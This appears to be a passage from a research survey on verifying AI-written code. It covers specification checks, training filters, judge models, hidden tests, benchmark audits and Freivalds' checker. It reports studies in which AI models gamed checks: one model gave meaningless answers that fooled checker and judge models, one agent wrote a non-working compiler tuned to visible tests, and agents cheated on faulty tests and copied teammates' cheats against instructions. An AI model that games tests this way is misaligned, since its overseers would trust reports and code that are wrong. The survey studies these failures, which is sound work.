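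One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model wrote a scenario in which the system refuses to record a measurement until the liquid reaches that temperature. Another provision requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before a Canadian company's name on certain labels, and the scenarios left this out. Readers notice omissions less easily than invented content. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software can then pass every test and still break the law.

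These ratings measure the readers' impressions, since Hassani and colleagues had no correct set of scenarios to compare them with. A reader who overlooked a missing clause would have given the scenario full marks.

### Which defects a specification can catch

Zietsman divides the defects that escape executable specifications into five classes and assigns a remedy to each. The billing examples in the table are invented.

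| Class | Why the specification misses the defect | Billing example | Zietsman's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody has written the condition yet | No scenario goes above 1,000 units | More complete specifications |
| B | Covering every case would cost too much | Some combination of plan, currency and discount fails | Property-based tests and varied AI reviewers |
| C | The defect depends on the running system | Two simultaneous uploads cause a double charge | Monitoring and load tests |
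| D | The defect is in the structure of the code | Billing code bypasses the agreed route to customer data | Tools that enforce design rules, then AI review |
| E | The specification itself is wrong | The contract omits the free trial months | User testing and feedback |

Zietsman calls the scheme untested and expects some boundaries to blur. The boundary between A and B depends on how much effort testing takes, so it moves whenever a tool makes testing easier. Class D shrinks as people write down design rules, because software can then enforce them. Zietsman reserves AI review mainly for what remains in D, which is intent that nobody recorded, such as a half-finished change of design.

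The boundary of class C is unclear. The rule "never charge twice for one upload" is easy to state in advance, even if the failure occurs only when two requests coincide. The hard part is checking the rule, so the double-charging defect may belong in class A or B. Zietsman acknowledges that researchers have already used specifications to find some concurrency bugs.

The sorting example fits both class A and class E. Nobody has yet written the rule about keeping the same elements (class A), and its absence makes the specification wrong (class E). The distinction affects the remedy, because Zietsman would fix class A with more specifications and leave class E to users, though no user testing is needed to discover that a sorting routine must not lose data.

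Class E would be more useful as two classes. In the first, the specification departs from a written requirement, as when a model misreads the contract. A checker that has the contract can find these defects, and claimcheck does so for some formal specifications. In the second, the requirement itself is wrong, as when the contract omits the free trial months, and someone has to ask the people who agreed to it. Zietsman's statement that no verification pipeline catches class E defects is true only of the second class.

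### Is a short specification easier to judge?

The practical argument for specifications is that a person can read them instead of the code. If a verifier has proved that a thousand lines of code meet two lines of logic, and the proof checker is sound, the reader needs to judge only the two lines. This works well for sorting.

But the specification isn't always shorter. The diamond program was one line of arithmetic, while its faithful specification took several. In Hassani and colleagues' study, the Gherkin text averaged 273 tokens, almost twice the length of the legal provisions.

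Even short specifications can also be hard to judge. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a model-written assertion about the result. The programmers judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. At these rates, if half of the assertions were wrong, 41% of those that programmers approved would be wrong. More experienced programmers did no better.

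The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion required the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so the required result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] was [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% accepted the correct assertion.

English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. An incomplete translation of the kind that Zeng and colleagues show to users could therefore mislead them.

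The experiment does not directly test the practical case, because nobody reviewed code alone for comparison. The functions were also short, so the assertions saved little reading. The incorrect assertions were false oracles, which reject some correct results. Evidence on specifications that are too weak is more limited. Programmers' ratings of how fully an assertion described the function correlated at only 0.18 with the share of bugs it could detect.

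People may be better at checking examples than formulas. *Intent Formalization* (2026) takes the view that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and proposes testing specifications on known inputs and outputs. A user confirms that sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]. A tool then changes the output, perhaps to [1, 2] or an empty list, and checks whether the specification rejects it. The weak sorting specification would accept both changed outputs. In the billing case, the contract's figure of $140 for 1,500 units would expose a formula based on the misreading.

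Kaufman and colleagues followed up their experiment by asking ten programmers to think aloud, and the results give this idea some support. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged an assertion to be wrong, the programmer had worked through an example that made it fail. When programmers relied partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. But the programmers mostly used failing examples to confirm existing suspicions, so a tool that produced such examples for every specification might reveal errors that nobody suspected.

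## Experiments in which the check steers training or an agent's work

In most of the experiments so far, the producer had finished before the check began, so the worst a bad check could do was approve an error. A check can do more harm when its results determine what the producer does next. Developers train models on outputs that passed a check, and coding agents revise programs until the tests pass. Both processes favour outputs that the check accepts, including those with errors it misses.

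### What a filter does to training data

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe this selection with a formula. Let p(c|x) be the probability that a model writes program c for task x, and let r(x,c) be the probability that a filter accepts that program. The accepted programs then have the distribution

q(c|x) = p(c|x) r(x,c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of the model's programs for the task that the filter accepts.

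Suppose the filter accepts all the programs the model writes for a task at the same rate, k. Then Z(x) is also k, the two cancel, and q equals p. The next model trains on the same mixture of programs as it would with no filter. This is true whether k is 100% or 10%, so a strict filter can be as useless as a lenient one.

If a filter accepts right and wrong programs at different rates, the effect compounds over several rounds. Suppose 40% of a model's billing programs follow the contract, the other 60% contain the misreading, and each new model exactly reproduces the accepted mixture. A filter that accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the incorrect ones raises the correct share to 86% after one round and 98% after two. A filter with the same misreading might accept 60% of the correct programs and 90% of the incorrect ones, which lowers the correct share to 31% after one round and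 8% after five.

Song and colleagues tested several filters on four small code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Two filters were external. One accepted code that compiled, and the other accepted code that was long enough and not too repetitive. Two others used the model's own scores. One kept the programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter that the model rated most strongly as "good" rather than "bad".

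The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets of short Python exercises, averaged over the four models in the study's full results.

| Filter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| None | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Code compiles | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Length and repetition | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Model finds the code predictable | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Model rates the code "good" | 12.7% | 8.6% |

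Every model scored lower at the end of training than at the start, whichever filter was used. The external filters also didn't consistently beat self-review. Filtering by the model's own "good" rating gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and using no filter gave the best MBPP+ score for two. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification, but no filter they tested kept training stable.

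The external filters failed because they did not test what the programs were supposed to do. For example, a billing function that implements the contract incorrectly can still compile. By the fifth round, about 90% of one model's programs passed the compilation filter. When the researchers ran 500 programs from a model trained with this filter for ten rounds, only 11% ran without an error, and 78% stopped because a software library was missing.

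In one case, the predictability filter accepted a larger share of a model's programs as the model's correctness fell. It accepted 16.7% of the programs by SantaCoder, the smallest model, in the first round and 23.5% in the fifth, while SantaCoder's MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. The study's abstract describes a similar pattern for the "good" rating, but that filter always kept a quarter of the programs, and the published tables don't give its scores.

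### Checkable rewards and model judges

Reinforcement learning often uses a check that tests whether an answer is right. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), this has so far worked where an exact checker exists, such as a known answer in mathematics or unit tests for code, while rewards from learned models have been fragile.

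Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared checkers that all had the correct answer to each mathematics problem. Checkers made of fixed rules were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The researchers therefore added a small language model to reconsider the answers that the rules had rejected, and also tried a version of this model with extra training as a checker. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B did on six sets of mathematics problems after training with each arrangement.

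| Checker used in training | Average score at its best |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules | 55.0 |
| Rules and the original helper | 57.3 |
| Rules and the specially trained helper | 55.6 |

On a fixed set of answers, the specially trained helper recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the original. But after about 450 training steps, Qwen's rewards rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. Qwen had learned to give meaningless answers that the helper accepted. An external reference offers little protection if the model being checked can fool the checker that applies it.

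Fixed rules avoid this problem but can reject correct answers, which is why the original helper improved the result. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar benefit from using a strong model as the checker when answers are hard to compare by rule. Checks that take little compute can also help. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a reward for passing static checks, which examine code without running it, improved three of four models.

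For tasks with no known answer, such as creative writing, the reward may depend entirely on a judge model's score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used the judges' scores to train other models. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave these models rose during training, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the same models began to fall.

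With judges that reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, but the trained models had learned to deceive both judges. One trained model, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, but it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so another developer's judge might have been harder to fool. Reasoning does not always help a checker. Huang and colleagues found that a checker that gave its verdict directly resisted exploitation throughout training.

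A model can also supply its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned a reward when its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same problem. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. With longer training, its performance could collapse, while training on correct answers kept producing gains. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar failures in every model it tested except one that specialised in mathematics.

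Song and colleagues' formula suggests a reason for the collapse. If a model gives the same answer every time, that answer always matches the majority answer, so the reward no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A small external reference can limit the damage. In the 2025 study, a few problems with known answers were enough to show when to stop training.

A model's own judgment can still be useful if the judge does not change during training. In *RLSR* (2025), a fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B graded another copy's solutions to integration problems as that copy trained. The trained copy's score on a competition set improved by 8%, to 43%, before levelling off. Integration may suit this arrangement because an answer is easy to check by differentiating it.

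### When an agent works to pass the tests

An agent can exploit a weak check without any training by revising its program until the tests pass. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 0.5% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. The tests are good, since they reject 99% of wrong programs. After one attempt, the tests will almost always fail, and the team will know it has no working program. But if the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, the program it delivers will be wrong two times out of three.

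The tests are the same in both cases, but retrying raises the chance of accepting a wrong program from 1% to 67%. On an easier task, where 30% of attempts are right, the same search would end with a wrong program only about 3% of the time. An agent that adapts to the test results could do better or worse than these random attempts, depending on whether it fixes the underlying fault or only gets the failing test to pass.

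Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much passing tests can overstate an agent's success. Their 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a specification and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the features, as a user would, without adding any requirements. The measure is

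gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for a solution. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

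In one run, the agent Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that compiled nothing but passed 97% of the visible tests. The second program failed every hidden test, but the search chose it because it scored higher on the visible ones.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. For example, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", a term for earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. But combining features is harder than building each one, so some of the gap would probably exist even if the agent had never seen a test.

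An earlier experiment by the same team gives better evidence that optimisation itself widens the gap. Agents tried to speed up 43 programs for graphics chips, guided by a quick public measurement. The researchers separately measured whether the programs made real workloads faster. After 10 steps, the share of programs that had improved on the public measurement was 26 percentage points higher than the share that had improved in real use. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. Asking the agents to review their own work for this problem helped in some settings and made the problem worse in others.

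Tests can also miss faults when nobody tries to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, which was not used in its development, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, because the standard suite checks only valid programs. Half of the hidden tests came from that same suite, so the hidden score overstates how well the compiler handles new tests. If it passed all the hidden tests from the suite, it passed only about 66% of the others.

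### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can learn from each other what a check accepts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this, most with gpt-5.6-luna. Each programming problem had one visible test with a wrong expected output, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, an automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, and agents could see a record of their teammates' work.

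The table gives rates for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that passing work is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

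The statement about acceptance seems to have been enough to start the cheating. When Vaid gave the statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such statement. An accepted cheat may spread because it looks like permission, because it shows how to pass, or both. Cheating was less common after an audit reversed the decision, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why many agents copied cheats they knew the check had rejected.

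The AI reviewer in the last row was also gpt-5.6-luna, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The automatic check would have accepted every cheat that passed the visible tests. The reviewer was a better check than the tests, even though it was the same model, because the error was in a test and the reviewer could detect that the code broke a rule. But rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated.

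Cheating also spread when agents could see each other's work but not whether it had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the previous work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of all agents were cheating after three more rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

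Starting with a fresh context removed most of the carry-over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

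Cheating rates differed greatly between models. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained one accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. These rates come from problems that no program could pass without cheating, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

### Tests that the agent never sees

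Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden (held-out) tests. In the hard-task example, suppose hidden tests reject 90% of the wrong programs that pass the visible tests. If the team runs them once, on the first program that passes the visible tests, it will accept a wrong program on 7% of tasks instead of 67%.

Hidden tests protect less if the team reuses them. If the team keeps asking for another program until one passes, it will end up with a wrong program on 17% of tasks, even if the agent learns nothing from the rejections. Detailed feedback would also make the hidden tests visible to the agent. A team that needs several rounds of revision should reserve some tests for the final decision.

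Hidden tests take work to build as well as time to run. SpecBench needed 2,783 of them on top of its 1,779 visible tests, plus a complete working program for each task to prove that the tests could be passed. Withholding a test also withholds information that could help an honest agent. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, though, more visible tests increased the gap by 25 points.

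An agent also can't report a mistake in a test it can't see. Claude could point out the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments because they were visible. A hidden test with a wrong expected result would reject correct work, and published benchmarks do contain such errors. Hiding a test doesn't help either when the test and the program share the same misreading, as in the billing example.

Hidden tests are also not always the best way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming contest problems in an environment that made cheating easy. Hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a model judge was highly effective in clear cases. A hidden test can show that a program is wrong, but telling an honest mistake from cheating requires reading the code.

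## Records of tests and reviews in use

Many coding benchmarks score a model's program using tests that the model never sees. Researchers have generally assumed that these tests correctly show whether a program works, but audits have found some that accept wrong code and many more that reject correct code.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, gave early evidence of the first kind of error. It added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, and models' scores fell because some wrong programs had passed the original tests. More recent audits have looked at benchmarks built from real software projects.

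### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. Its patch must pass the tests that came with the developers' fix. OpenAI released this selection in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

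OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three bugs that the developers had fixed together.

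The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and any flawed tasks among the 362 unaudited ones would raise that share. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had merged every fix in the set. A merged fix shows that one solution was good, but its tests may still reject other good solutions.

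OpenAI's audit had little chance of finding tests that are too lenient. Models easily pass tests that accept wrong patches, and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 passed consistently.

The other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could also reproduce details of some original fixes. The tests were still external references, but a pass no longer showed that the model had worked out the solution.

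OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five engineers reviewed each task separately. In the agent review, 27.4% of the benchmark was classified as broken, while the engineers classified 34.1% as broken.

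The table separates the two kinds of error. For SWE-bench Pro, the middle column covers all broken tasks whose main flaw was something other than a lenient test. Most had overly strict tests, or prompts that omitted or contradicted what the tests required.

| Audit | Mainly at risk of rejecting correct code | Mainly at risk of accepting wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 difficult tasks | 54.3% | Not measured |
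| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 23.3% | 4.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 24.7% | 9.4% |

The engineers and the agents roughly agreed about how many tasks reject correct code, but the engineers found more than twice as many lenient tests as the agents did. Recognizing that a test is too lenient requires noticing what is missing from it, which models also found difficult with specifications. Both figures may be too low, because OpenAI did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

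Models can sometimes pass a broken task. Their scores on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which would have been impossible if every task in the middle column rejected every correct patch. Some models had probably guessed or memorized what the tests required.

### What maintainers would have merged

A patch can also pass the tests and still be one that the project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, which evaluates AI systems, did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

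The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so a maintainer's verdict is a noisy check. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

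The maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. These tests weren't meant to detect poor style, so the refusal rate overstates how often the tests accepted wrong code. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that maintainers refused only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in that respect.

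Some of the refusals, however, were over more than small details. METR also asked how close each patch was to one that the maintainer would merge. About 85% of the human patches were rated above 80%. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on the choice of check. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes successfully half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

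METR also looked for patches that the tests had rejected but a maintainer would have accepted, and found one among 27 tasks. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that would reject some correct solution. Such a test can still correctly reject a particular patch that has another fault. METR's sample was also small and not random.

This is not a fair comparison between people and models. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their patches after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks. The models are also more than a year old, so maintainers may refuse patches from current models less often.

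### Generated tests in later versions of a project

A test that accepts wrong code does further harm if a team keeps it. Developers use *regression tests* to check that later changes don't alter what a program already does. If a model writes such a test from faulty code, the test may treat the fault as correct behaviour, as in the experiments on tests written after the code. The test will then fail when someone fixes the fault. In the billing example, a developer who corrects the total from $120 to $140 would have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

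Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the histories of the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison, in the code from 145 merged changes. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that detected it. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and had it write a test for the changed lines, with up to six turns to get the test to pass.

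A test *enforces* a fault if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code, and *reveals* the fault if it does the opposite. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that enforced the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
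| Tests that revealed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Tests that passed on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Tests that failed on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tools of this kind keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they discard or rewrite any test that exposes a fault in that code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. They suggest that a tool should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code rather than discarding or rewriting it.

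They then moved each fault and its enforcing test forward through as many as 49 later changes to the project. By the end, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the other cases dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. A generated test detected the fault in only seven of the 2,480 cases, all in pandas, where later code happened to crash on it.

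The projects' own tests did somewhat better. A test written by the developers later failed on the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. When the researchers let faults from many changes build up in one copy of a project, up to 24 at a time, the developers' tests caught 14% to 30% of them individually.

The project histories are real, but the researchers added the faults and the generated tests. They put each fault back into every later version, and nobody in the simulation could notice a wrong result and fix it. A wrong expected result in a test stays there until someone changes it, so the high survival rate is partly built into the design. The study shows that ordinary development rarely exposes such a fault by accident, but not how long real teams take to find one. The planted faults were also simpler than many real bugs, and a stronger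 model might recognise more of them.

### Reviews based on a company's written rules

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SGCR*, tested a model reviewer with an external reference on a live Java project at HiThink Research. Experienced developers had written the reference, a set of 140 rules on code quality, security, performance and the company's business logic.

The system uses these rules in two ways. In the first, several copies of a model review the code using the rules, and another model merges their comments. In the second, a model looks for problems without seeing the rules. The system then retrieves the rules most relevant to each suspected problem, and more copies of the model use them to decide whether the problem is real. Wang and colleagues added the second method because a reviewer with a checklist may stop looking for anything else.

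They compared the system with the same model reviewing code without the rules, measuring the share of suggestions that developers adopted in their final code.

| Reviewer | Suggestions | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no rules | 248 | 55 | 22% |
| Full system | 279 | 117 | 42% |

Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 90.9%, which comes from dividing the rounded rates. Calculated from the counts, the gain is about 89%. Developers adopted 37% of suggestions with only the part that starts from the rules, and 29% with only the part that starts from the model's own suspicions.

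Wang and colleagues measured the gain in suggestions adopted and did not count defects found or missed. A reviewer that commented only on obvious problems with variable names could have an adoption rate of 100% without finding a bug. Developers may also accept a comment more readily when it cites a company rule, whether or not the change matters. In interviews, they said they trusted the suggestions more because each was linked to a rule.

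The rules also may not account for all of the improvement. The full system used several copies of the model and filtered their comments, but it was compared with a standard review by one model. A fairer test would give the reviewer without rules the same number of copies and the same filtering.

General rules also give a reviewer only part of what they need. A rule might require developers to store money in whole cents, but it wouldn't give the price a particular customer agreed to pay. The billing function could follow all 140 rules and still apply the discount to the wrong units.

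Other companies have chosen different measures. Mandal and Jiang (2025), in *Grounded AI for Code Review*, describe a system that starts from the results of static checks. They measured how many violations of C and C++ safety standards remained, which is closer to counting defects. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, about a review system in a live online service, uses "key bug inclusion". This measure is meant to show whether the comments include the most important bug, so someone has to know what that bug was.

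### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A company's review records contain only the errors that somebody found. Statisticians have a method, called capture–recapture, for estimating how many remain. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the second reviewer found 90% of the errors that the first reviewer found, it probably found about 90% of all errors. This inference holds only if the reviewers miss errors independently.

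The method fails badly in the earlier example, where two reviewers each miss 14% of bugs, mostly misreadings of the contract. Out of 1,000 bugs, each reviewer finds 860, and about 812 appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 910. Together the reviewers have found about 907, so about three bugs seem to remain, when the actual number is about 93. Their records look more complete when they miss more of the same bugs.

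An outside oracle solves this problem only for the errors it can detect. Someone could estimate the errors it misses by checking a random sample of approved changes against the original requirements, but none of the company studies did this.

### Failures after release

Once software is in use, some errors that reviewers missed show up as crashes and complaints. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals each year about *throughput*, which is how quickly their teams deliver changes, and *instability*, which reflects how often those changes cause failures or extra work.

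DORA's 2024 survey linked AI use to estimated falls of 1.5% in throughput and 7.2% in stability, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) linked AI adoption to higher throughput, but still to higher instability. RedMonk (2025) reports that by then 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

Harvey and DeBellis (2025) argue in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, which drew on nearly 5,000 responses, that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. They write that a larger volume of changes leads to instability when a team lacks strong automated testing and similar controls.

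DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI points the same way, according to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). In the report's model, the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. If the team also went from 100 changes a month to 125, its monthly failures would rise by half, from 5 to 7.5. The post also gives increases of 242% in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) and nearly 60% in monthly incidents, but these figures are too unclear to use as evidence. Both could describe the same teams over the same period only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which would be odd because the post also reports more work getting done.

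The DORA surveys are weak evidence about circular checks. They show that AI use correlates with instability, but teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways, and the published results don't separate code that a model reviewed from code that people or independent tests checked. A team could also have more failures simply because it changes its software more often. In March 2026, DORA listed heavy verification work among the hidden burdens of AI-written code, so some teams may be spending more effort on checking and still not keeping up with it.

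Records of failures in use also miss some errors. A customer billed $120 instead of $140 has little reason to complain, so the fault may never appear in a list of incidents.

Records of automated tests show a more recent improvement. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million runs of automated builds and tests in August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells a service for running them. The success rate on the main versions of its customers' software had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were running more checks in each run, although most were not delivering software any faster. Either better code or tests that models had written to agree with the code would produce this pattern, and the success rate alone cannot show which did.

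## Machine-checked proofs: what they guarantee and recorded failures

The detection rates in the earlier experiments all depend on the producer. For some tasks, however, a checker can catch any wrong answer with a known minimum probability, regardless of the producer.

Freivalds' test, the shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, is a simple example. A producer receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should be their product. The checker picks a random vector r of n zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

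Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker finds the error. It also finds the error if r is (1, 1), but misses it if r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), because the two results match.

No wrong product can pass more than half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that is not zero, in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr is a sum in which d is multiplied by the jth entry of r. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. The checker is equally likely to pick either value, so

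P(a wrong C passes k rounds) ≤ (1/2)^k.

After 20 rounds, the probability is below one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying A by B in the ordinary way.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is at most 1/2 for every wrong answer, so the test can catch any error, and each new round is as likely to catch it as the first. Repeating an AI review achieves much less, since Zietsman's reviewers nearly always gave the same verdict in all five runs. But the producer must not know r when it returns C, or it could return a wrong table that agrees with AB on that list, much as an agent can write a program that passes only the tests it can see.

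In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined this idea in general terms. Their *program checker* receives an input x and a program P meant to calculate a function f. If P is right on every input, the checker approves the answer. If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports a fault. In both cases it may err with a tiny probability that the user sets. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to need much less time than P, not counting its calls to P, so that it could not just repeat the calculation and would have to do something different.

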